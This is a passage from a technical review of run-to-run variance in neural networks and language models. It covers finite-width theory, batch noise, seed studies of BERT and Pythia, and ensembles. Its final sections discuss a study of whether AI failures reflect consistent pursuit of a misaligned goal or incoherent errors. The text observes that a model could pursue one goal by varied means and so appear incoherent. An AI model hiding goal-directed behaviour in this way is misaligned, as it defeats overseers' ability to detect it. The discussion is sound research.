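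Fully connected networks did better in the lazy regime than with feature learning on most data sets, but convolutional networks did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10. Going from three to nine hidden layers barely changed the error of the ensemble but made single networks worse, presumably because depth increases the variance from initialisation, as Neal and colleagues had measured. The variance also rose steeply when α√h was below about 0.0001, and Geiger and colleagues didn't explain why.

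### When more data makes variance the main problem

A variance that shrinks with width can still dominate the error if the rest of the error shrinks faster. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) looked for the training-set size m at which this happens. Their networks learned a polynomial of the input's component along one direction in a ten-dimensional space, without label noise. For each setting, they trained 400 networks by full-batch gradient descent, one for each combination of 20 training sets and 20 random initializations. Widths ranged from 30 to 2,150 and training sets from 30 to 10,000 examples.

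They defined the onset as the size at which averaging over starts removes half of the test error. It grew roughly as √h. On this task, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as 1/m², while the variance from initialisation is about 1/h. The two are equal when

1/m² ≈ 1/h, or m ≈ √h

If the infinite-width error falls as m^(−β) instead, the onset is at about m = h^(1/β). Atanasov and colleagues expect β to be below 2 on realistic tasks, so variance would become the main problem only with more data. With β = 1/2, for example, a network four times as wide could use 16 times as much data before reaching the onset, compared with twice as much on the polynomial task.

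Feature learning delayed the onset and lowered the error that remained beyond it. ResNets trained to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 showed the same qualitative pattern, although their ensembles varied the batch order as well as the starting weights. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) reports the onset in linear random-feature models, so feature learning isn't necessary for it.

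The grid of 400 networks also allows a symmetric decomposition. Atanasov and colleagues found that averaging over training sets with a fixed initialisation didn't lower the error much. Such averaging removes both the main effect of the data and its interaction with the initialisation, so both must be small here. Most of the variance that ensembles removed must therefore be the main effect of initialisation. This is consistent with the theorem that the interaction dominates at the threshold, because a network of width 1,000 in this experiment has about a million weights, which puts it far beyond the threshold.

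Atanasov and colleagues also computed the neural tangent kernel from a trained network's final weights and used it for ordinary kernel regression. The test error was almost the same as the network's in both regimes. A feature-learning network therefore still resembles a linear fit on a set of features, as in the solvable models, but its features depend on the training data as well as on the random initialization.

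In one test with networks of width 100, averaging the networks' final kernels and fitting once with the average kernel gave a lower error than averaging the networks' predictions. The advantage was clear for lazy networks and negligible for networks that had learned features.

### How feature learning reduces the variance

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated the variance during training. They started from a theory of infinitely wide networks that tracks the statistics of the units instead of individual weights, and derived the leading correction for finite width. For any fixed strength of feature learning γ, the correction to the variance is proportional to 1/h. In the previous experiments, γ corresponds to 1/(α√h).

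The lazy case is simple for one training example with label y. If the kernel has the value K at that example, the remaining error after time t is y e^(−Kt). Suppose K varies between random starts with variance κ/h around a mean K̄. To leading order, the variance of the remaining error is

(κ/h) y² t² e^(−2K̄t)

The variance across networks at a training input grows at first because some networks learn faster than others. It peaks at t = 1/K̄ and disappears as all the networks fit the label. At a new input, some variance remains.

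Feature learning changes K itself. For a two-layer network without a nonlinearity, again trained on one example in very small steps, the equations are

df/dt = K(y − f)

dK/dt = 4γ² f(y − f)

It follows that K² − 4γ²f² never changes. If the output goes from 0 to y, the kernel goes from its starting value K₀ to √(K₀² + 4γ²y²). The added term is the same for every start, so the random part matters less. Take y = 1 and two starts with K₀ = 1.8 and 2.2, which are 10 percent below and above 2:

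| Strength of feature learning γ | Final kernels | Distance from their midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 and 2.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.69 and 2.97 | 5% |
| 2 | 4.39 and 4.57 | 2% |

Bordelon and Pehlevan checked their theory against 1,000 nonlinear two-layer networks of width 256, also trained on one example. The networks' predictions at a new input varied less when γ was larger, as expected.

More data, by contrast, increases the variance. In a two-layer linear network with m unrelated training inputs, the variance of the training predictions is of order m/h, because each example contributes its own random error. In a deeper, four-layer linear network, stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance during training, even though the final kernels varied less relative to their size.

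Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight six-layer convolutional networks at each width on real images from CIFAR-10. At a given time, the wider networks had higher variance because they learned faster, but when ensembles were compared at the same training accuracy, the wider networks had lower variance. Narrow networks learned more slowly on average, so their ensembles still had higher error at any given time. Width therefore affects the variance and also the bias that remains before training finishes. Geiger and colleagues' ensembles didn't show this effect on bias because they trained every network until it fitted all its data.

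### The variance that small batches add

For gradient noise, the available theory mostly returns to fixed random features. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, analysed a linear random-feature model trained with step size η on random batches of B examples. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. Its variance is roughly proportional to the current training loss divided by B.
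2. Each step multiplies the gradient by η, so it adds a variance proportional to η²/B to the weights.
3. If training time t means the number of steps times η, one unit of time contains 1/η steps. Noise therefore enters at the rate η/B.
4. Later steps pull the weights back towards a good fit, which gradually removes the noise from earlier steps.

Together these give

test error(t) = G(t) + (η/B) ∫₀ᵗ k(t − s) L(s) ds

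G(t) is the error of training without noise, L(s) is the training loss at the earlier time s, and k describes how much of the noise from time s still affects the test error at time t. Because the model is linear, the weights averaged over all possible batches follow noise-free training exactly, so batch noise adds no bias and the integral is pure variance. When this variance is small, doubling the batch size halves it. If η/B is too large, the noise raises the training loss, which creates more noise, and training becomes unstable.

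Later in training, the noise term depends on how the training loss changes over time. In a single direction where the loss has curvature c, k(t − s) is about c²e^(−2c(t−s)). If the training loss levels off at L, the noise term settles at about (η/B)cL/2. If the training loss falls to zero as L₀e^(−2ct), the noise term is about (η/B)L₀c²t e^(−2ct), which also goes to zero.

An over-parameterised linear model that starts from zero and reaches an exact fit ends at the same smallest-norm solution with or without batch noise, which justifies leaving batch order out of the theory of exact fits. The noise matters if training stops early or the model can't fit the data exactly.

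In terms of the symmetric decomposition, the noise term contains every part of the variance that involves batch order. Atanasov and colleagues do not divide it further in their main analysis, but part of the division follows from symmetry. During a single pass through independent examples, changing the order only relabels the examples, so the average prediction over training sets is the same for every order. Batch order therefore has no main effect and no interaction with the starting weights alone, so all the variance it causes also involves the data. This holds for any network, linear or not.

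*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the dependence on training time for a solvable model that does learn features and sees new data at every step. For infinite width, the loss is approximately proportional to

t^(−βc) + (η/B) t^(−(1 − 1/a)c), where c = max(1, 2/(1 + β))

Here β is the rate at which the loss would fall without noise or feature learning, and the k-th eigenvalue of the kernel is proportional to k^(−a). Feature learning makes both terms fall faster by the factor c, but only on hard tasks, where β is below 1. With β = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the noise term falls as t^(−0.44) instead of t^(−0.33).

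Label noise prevents this term from vanishing. On new data, the loss can't fall below the variance of the labels, so the gradients stay noisy until the step size falls or the batch grows. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) includes this lasting source of error in a random-feature model and lets the step size and batch size change during training.

### How the peak grows with training time

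The variance at the interpolation threshold is infinite only if the model is trained to the end. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) derived how this variance grows during training for random-feature ensembles whose batches come in the same order on every pass. At the threshold, where the number of features N equals the number of examples m, the variance over random features grows as √t late in training when there is no label noise or batch noise.

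A rough calculation gives the same rate. At N = m, some combinations of features have a tiny size s across the training set, and these sizes are spread roughly evenly near zero. By time t, training has fitted the combinations larger than about 1/√t. Each contributes an error proportional to 1/s², and adding these errors from s = 1/√t upward gives a total proportional to √t. Stopping early leaves the smallest combinations unfitted, which explains why early stopping usually removed the peak in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues.

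Averaging E models with different features divides the growing variance by E. The error that all the models share, which includes the bias and the main effect of the data, stays bounded. The best stopping time therefore depends on the size of the ensemble. If all the target's coefficients are equal, the shared error approaches its limit as 1/t, so the error to minimise is

D/t + H√t/E

with constants D and H. The minimum is at a time proportional to E^(2/3), so an ensemble eight times as large should train four times as long.

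*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that, in the limit of large random-feature models, the test loss is the same for every draw of features and data, although individual predictions differ. Similarly, Jordan's well-trained ResNets had almost the same true accuracy but disagreed on many images.

### How fast training forgets where it started

A random-feature model keeps its initial features throughout training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is true of real networks by varying the scale of the random initial weights. They trained nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, using 25 scales, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, for 6,250 runs in all. They averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, and used the gap between the best and worst scales to measure how much the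 trained network still depended on its initialization.

| Training method | Gap at batch size 16 (points) | Gap at batch size 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, step size 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| The same, step size 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| The same, step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Step size 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01 on squared weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

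The gap is 26.5 points, even though all the networks fitted more than 99.5 percent of their training labels. Training for 5,000 passes left the gap essentially unchanged. A standard, well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and augmentation reduced it to 0.0 points at batch size 128 and reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

A model with two weights, a and b, and prediction abx shows how a network can fit its data while its weights still depend on their initial values. Training in very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. With x = y = 1, training may end at a = b = 1 from one initialization and at a = 2, b = 0.5 from another. Both fit exactly, but they differ in a² − b² because their initial weights did. A penalty λ on the squared weights shrinks a² − b² as e^(−2λt). Finite steps with random batches also change it, but much more slowly.

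Das and colleagues therefore propose measuring forgetting by accumulated quantities instead of passes through the data. For batch noise, the quantity is the sum of η²/B over all steps, which is the noise rate η/B times the total training time. For a weight penalty it is the sum of λη, and for Adam and similar optimisers the sum of η. At step size 0.001 and batch size 128, the batch-noise sum is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, and in both cases the network still depends on its starting point. With a weight penalty, a gap of 17.4 points remained when the sum of λη was 0.94, and the gap fell below 1 point when the sum was 4.7. These are rules of thumb from simple models, and the experiments cover only one family of networks on one data set.

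The gap is a difference between averages over seeds, not a variance between seeds. But any figure for bias or initialisation variance depends on the distribution of starting weights, including its scale. With slow stochastic gradient descent, two researchers who choose different scales could therefore get quite different figures for the same network and data.

The training method may also determine whether initialisation is a separate source of variance. In the polynomial experiments, which used small steps and no batch noise, the starting weights had a large main effect. In Jordan's ResNets, which trained with ordinary batches, the starting weights had almost no main effect on accuracy, although changing them alone still produced nearly the full variance. A plausible explanation is that noise and weight decay erase the separate effect of the starting weights, while unstable training still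 makes each run end differently. One could test this by training each set of starting weights with many batch orders under each method, and checking whether predictions averaged over batch orders still differ between sets.

### What theory has yet to cover

The 1/h decline in variance and the benefit of averaging over initializations carry over from random features to networks that learn their features. The size of the variance does not, because it also depends on the strength of feature learning and on how training proceeds. The explanation of the peak is harder to extend because Bordelon and Pehlevan's leading-order theory breaks down when the number of examples becomes comparable to the width, a case they leave open. They also derived their equations using methods from physics, without a full proof.

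Solving those equations for a deep network is also impractical. The general calculation needs a matrix whose number of entries grows as T⁴m⁴ for T training steps and m examples, or 10¹⁶ entries for only 100 of each. Yang, Miao and Bordelon can track training at the interpolation threshold because the features in their model stay fixed, and they list feature learning and reshuffled batches as open problems. None of these papers derives the main effects and interactions of starting weights, data and batch order for a feature-learning network near its interpolation threshold.

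## Since 2020: language models trained more than once

Most language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains briefly on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Researchers can repeat fine-tuning hundreds of times, but pretraining usually takes too much computation to repeat. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) needed about 1,728 chip-hours for each pretraining run of BERT-Base, a tiny model by current standards. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models no larger than 410 million weights so that they could use more seeds.

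As a result, most research on a language model uses a single published copy, and nobody knows which of its properties a second run would reproduce. Existing repeated pretraining runs vary the seeds but keep the training text fixed, so they don't measure sampling variance.

### One pretrained model, fine-tuned many times

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Jesse Dodge and colleagues ran 2,100 fine-tunings of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words, on four language tasks. One random seed set the initial weights of the new final layer, which turns BERT's output into an answer, and another set the order of the training examples. The two seeds contributed about equally to the variance in scores. On a given task, some initial weights and some data orders were consistently better than others, and some initial weights did well on several tasks.

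Consistent winners mean that each source has a main effect. Jordan found almost no main effects in image classifiers after long training. The difference may arise because fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes through the data. The sources of variance in Jordan's experiments also overlapped less when training was short.

Fine-tuned models can differ in ways that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On held-out examples from the same data set, accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent. They also tested the models on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent.

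McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that the network has no strong built-in preference among them. Some of the 100 models used syntax, while others relied mostly on word overlap between the two sentences. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues found that these two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

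A larger model's results can vary more between runs than a smaller one's. Jordan compared the unstable fine-tuning of BERT-Large with that of the smaller BERT-Base, running each 1,000 times on the same small set of sentence pairs. The standard deviation of test error between runs was 2.24 percentage points for BERT-Large and 0.80 for BERT-Base. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21 points for BERT-Base, and the variance of true accuracy was about 100 times as large for BERT-Large. The 15 percent of BERT-Base runs that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

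Newer models can be unstable too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they retrained one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a wider range than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, more than they could run. But the seed had no visible effect on the language of the reasoning, which was Greek in all three runs.

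### Pretraining repeated from the beginning

Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT-Base 25 times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and data order. As a test case, they trained five systems on top of each pretrained model to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. They measured each system's accuracy and its gender bias, defined as the correlation between how it treated 60 occupations and the actual share of women in each. Accuracy was 62.6 percent, plus or minus 1.2 points, and hardly depended on the pretraining seed. The bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Much of this variation came from the pretraining seed, and some came from training the five systems.

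Someone who studied only one of these models could therefore have concluded that BERT has either hardly any gender bias on this test or a great deal. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, a procedure for drawing conclusions about the training method instead of a single trained model. It resamples the pretraining seeds and the test examples with replacement, recomputes the result each time, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

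They applied it to two ways of reducing the bias, both using text in which the pronouns had been swapped between genders. Training the existing models a little longer on this text lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). This comparison is precise because each model is compared with itself, which cancels any effect of the pretraining seed that is the same before and after. Pretraining 25 new models on the swapped text lowered the correlation further, to 0.192, compared with about 0.256 for the longer training. That difference looked convincing when they resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also resampled the test's 60 occupations (p = 0.132), and using more seeds would not reduce the uncertainty from having so few occupations.

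van der Wal and colleagues extended Pythia, a family of public models that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. With the original runs, this makes 50, or ten seeds per size. The seed sets the initial weights and also how the program shuffles documents and packs them into training sequences.

Average scores were mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. To compare answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

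κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On multiple-choice questions, agreement with the original run peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. The early peak may only be because all the models start with the same wrong default answer.

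Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, and only these two had sudden spikes in training loss. Statistics of their weights deviated from the usual pattern long before their scores dropped. However, van der Wal and colleagues could predict a run's final accuracy from such statistics only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, too late to save much computing time.

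The suite also includes runs of the 160-million-weight model in which only the initial weights or only the data order changes. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used three runs of each kind to check their finding that literature moved the models towards their final weights mainly early in training, and scientific and technical text mainly later. The pattern was broadly the same whichever seed varied.

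### A rough split of the variance in loss

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, repeating the text many times. Their hardware gave exactly reproducible results, so initial weights and data order were the only sources of randomness. They trained five models for each row of this table:

| What varied | Standard deviation of loss | Variance (× 10⁻⁵) |
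|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.008207 | 6.735 |
| Initial weights only | 0.007605 | 5.784 |
| Data order only | 0.007213 | 5.203 |

The two lower rows both include the interaction, so their sum exceeds the total by that amount:

interaction = 5.784 + 5.203 − 6.735 = 4.25

The interaction between the initial weights and the data order would account for 63 percent of the total variance, the initial weights alone for 23 percent, and the data order alone for 14 percent. Kim and colleagues don't do this calculation, and its result is very uncertain. A variance estimated from five runs has a standard error of about 71 percent of its value, which gives the 63 percent a standard error of well over 100 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with no interaction. The percentages also describe variance in the average loss over about four million tokens, not in individual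 predictions.

The ensembles in the same study provide better evidence about predictions. Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescale them, which removes variance without changing the bias. A single model had a loss of 3.57, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.34 as the ensemble grows. The difference, 0.23 nats per token, is therefore an estimate of the variance between seeds for a fixed training text. It is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.008 in the loss, so these models, like Jordan's classifiers, are about equally good but disagree on many individual predictions.

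Ensembles that varied only the initial weights or only the data order got most of this benefit, and varying the order helped somewhat more. If varying the initial weights alone removes a share s₁ of the variance between seeds, and varying the order alone removes s₂, then the interaction's share is s₁ + s₂ − 1. For example, if s₁ and s₂ were both 80 percent, the interaction's share would be 60 percent. The ensemble results therefore support a large interaction without relying on the five-run variances, although each of these ensembles used only one value of the other seed.

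### Averaging models when text is scarce

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay for each size, up to more than 30 times the usual value, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Theory predicts the same for random-feature regression with the best ridge penalty. These are the lowest losses they estimate for 200 million tokens:

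| Method | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-weight models, tuned as single models | 3.34 |
| The same, tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many models of infinite size | 3.17 |

All but the first are extrapolations from fitted curves. The real ensembles had only a few members, but an ensemble of three 300-million-weight models already did better than 3.43.

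The ensemble did best when its members trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, settings that are worse for a single model. This is probably because they lower the bias and raise the variance, and averaging then removes the added variance. In random-feature models, the best training time also increases with the size of the ensemble.

The ensemble's advantage over a single large model goes against the theorem of Ruben and colleagues, which favours a single tuned model. As a possible explanation, Kim and colleagues point to Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature learning. In that theory, if several features each suffice for most examples, a single network tends to learn only one, while separately trained networks learn different ones. A random-feature model can't show this effect because it doesn't learn features. The ensemble's members still have to be large enough, since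 even infinitely many models with 150 million weights would do worse than the single-model limit.

Kim and colleagues also express the gains as savings in data. To reach a loss of 3.17, the standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, matched the loss the standard method would reach with 3.75 times as much text. The savings were similar up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount they tested, but commercial models train on trillions.

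An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use because every member has to process the input. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of this text and the original training text. This single model kept 83 percent of the improvement gained by averaging the eight.

They also built ensembles by further training Llama 3.2, an existing model with three billion weights, on mathematical text. After training on four billion tokens, one model averaged 35.8 percent on three mathematics tests and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6 percent. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier team's settings averaged 39.2 percent. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but part of it comes from better training settings, and the ensemble takes eight times as much compute to run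 as a single model.

### How much of the pretraining seed survives fine-tuning

Dodge and McCoy started every run from the same pretrained model, so they couldn't measure the pretraining seed's contribution. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied both pretraining and fine-tuning, which was feasible because they used small transformers in an artificial setting. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared as a code number, so a model had to learn the map from the statements.

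Yang and Park pretrained 278 models with different initial weights and data orders. They then fine-tuned each one to give the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The final pretraining losses were all within a 5 percent band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Most models did well on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, with a median accuracy of 89 percent, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Pretraining loss was a poor guide for choosing a model, since only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 best.

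To compare the two stages, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Differences between the pretrained models explained 89.9 percent of the variance in accuracy. This figure is probably too high for a typical set of models, because Yang and Park had picked the seven to cover the range from bad to excellent. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6 percent. In the symmetric decomposition, this 73.6 percent is the main effect of the pretraining run, and the other 26.4 percent combines the main effect of the fine-tuning seed with the interaction between seed and run.

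The result of a pretraining run itself depends on initial weights and data order. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined each one's initial weights with every other one's data order, which required 90 new pretraining runs. Initial weights alone did not explain a run's success, since the weights from higher-scoring runs did not tend to do better with other data orders. The correlation between a run's original score and the average score of its initial weights with the other orders was −0.12. The corresponding correlation for data order was 0.02. The best new combination scored 36 percent, while the two runs it came from had scored 30 and 25 percent.

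This looks like the interaction in the small tables of predictions, where neither source is good or bad by itself. But Yang and Park ran each combination only once, so they can't separate the interaction from other differences between repeated runs, such as the effect of the fine-tuning seed. Ten seeds also give imprecise correlations. True values around 0.5 would still be compatible with the data, so the grid is good evidence against a dominant main effect but not against a moderate one.

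In another experiment, Yang and Park tested what makes a run good. They trained poor models to match the internal activations of a good one, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from below 10 percent to 27 or 28 percent. Training the same models to match the good model's output probabilities made their outputs more similar to it but did not improve accuracy. So two runs can make nearly the same predictions after pretraining and still respond differently to further training. Measuring the variance of predictions at the end of pretraining does not reveal this difference.

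They partly confirmed this on the ten Pythia seeds with 160 million weights. After fine-tuning on invented facts about people, cities and countries, the seeds answered between 21 and 32 percent of questions that required combining two facts. Copying a good seed's activations raised the worst seed from 22 to 40 percent. Only holding the worst seed close to its own activations raised it to 26 percent. Copying worked only with deep layers, and nobody has tested it on models of commercial size.

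### One model that answers many times

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt without retraining, because the program usually draws each token at random from the predicted probabilities. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the bias-variance decomposition to this randomness. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, as a system with a misaligned goal might, or by behaving unpredictably.

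They kept the model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to each question, generally using the decomposition for cross-entropy. Averages run over repeated answers instead of repeated trainings. For two of the benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from one answer to the next. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, summed over all questions q:

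error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q)

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistakes, and a value of 1 means that its errors cancel in the average. In the earlier example, a model gave the correct one of two options a probability of 0.5 in one attempt and 0.9 in the next. The bias was 0.288 and the variance was 0.112, so the error-incoherence was 0.112/0.399, or 28 percent. If the other option were correct, the variance would be the same but the bias would be 1.386, and the error-incoherence would be 7 percent. Error-incoherence therefore depends on how wrong the average answer is as well as on how much the answers vary.

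Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about an AI's own goals and safety. They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the minimum of a simple function.

For SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests a model's code passed, scored a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and used squared error. If a model passes a certain test with probability p, its expected error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p, the pass rate. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that a randomly chosen attempt had failed. On a single test, a model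 that improves without becoming perfect therefore always becomes more incoherent by this measure.

The most consistent result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. Except in Sonnet 4, asking models to reason longer reduced incoherence, but this effect was much smaller.

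The effect of model size depended on the task. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. On the task of imitating an optimiser, bias fell faster than variance as the transformers grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Error-incoherence can rise in this way even when the larger model is more accurate and more predictable. For example, if bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent.

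As the theory predicts, averaging E answers from o4-mini on GPQA made the variance proportional to 1/E, for E up to 32, and didn't change the bias. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that they didn't investigate why longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors, and that for open-ended safety questions they could measure only how much the answers varied, because bias is defined only when there is a known correct answer. Their results also come from tasks where they believe the training objectives matched the intended ones. If an objective is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, since better training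 would make a model follow the wrong objective more closely.

Varied answers are also doubtful evidence that a model has no goal. A model could pursue one goal by different means in each attempt, and would then show high variance on unit tests or multiple-choice answers. Conversely, a model can give the same wrong answer every time because of a false belief rather than a goal. Error-incoherence measures how consistent the outcomes are, and identifying their cause requires other evidence.

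### Why sampled answers can't stand in for retrained models

If both training and answering are random, the law of total variance splits the variance into two terms. The first term is the variance of the answers from a single model, averaged over training runs. Hägele and colleagues estimate it for one training run of each model. The second term measures how much a model's average answer changes from one training run to another, and a single model contains no information about it. Two extreme cases, with answers A and B coded as 1 and 0, show that either term can be zero while the other is large:

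| Case | Variance between answers of one model | Variance between retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the training runs always give A, the other half always B | 0 | 0.25 |
| Every training run gives A and B equally often | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first case, each model looks perfectly consistent, but its answer depends on chance in training. Hägele and colleagues would count such a wrong answer entirely as bias, because they hold the training run fixed. A consistent error in one model therefore doesn't show that the training method reliably produces that error. Drawing more answers from the same model can't show whether it does, and averaging them can't remove the error.

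Changing how a language model picks its answers can also remove the variance between repeated attempts at a question while leaving the variance between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos always took the most probable next token, so repeated attempts should have given the same answer apart from rounding errors. Their three fine-tuned models still differed by up to 7.7 points.

For the same reason, results about retraining don't predict how error-incoherence changes with size. The fall in variance for wider networks and the peak at the interpolation threshold both concern differences between separately trained networks. A larger model could agree more closely with its retrained copies and still vary more between its own answers. Measuring both kinds of variance would require many answers from each of several retrained models. The Pythia seeds would allow this for small models, but outsiders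 have only one training run of each commercial model that Hägele and colleagues tested.
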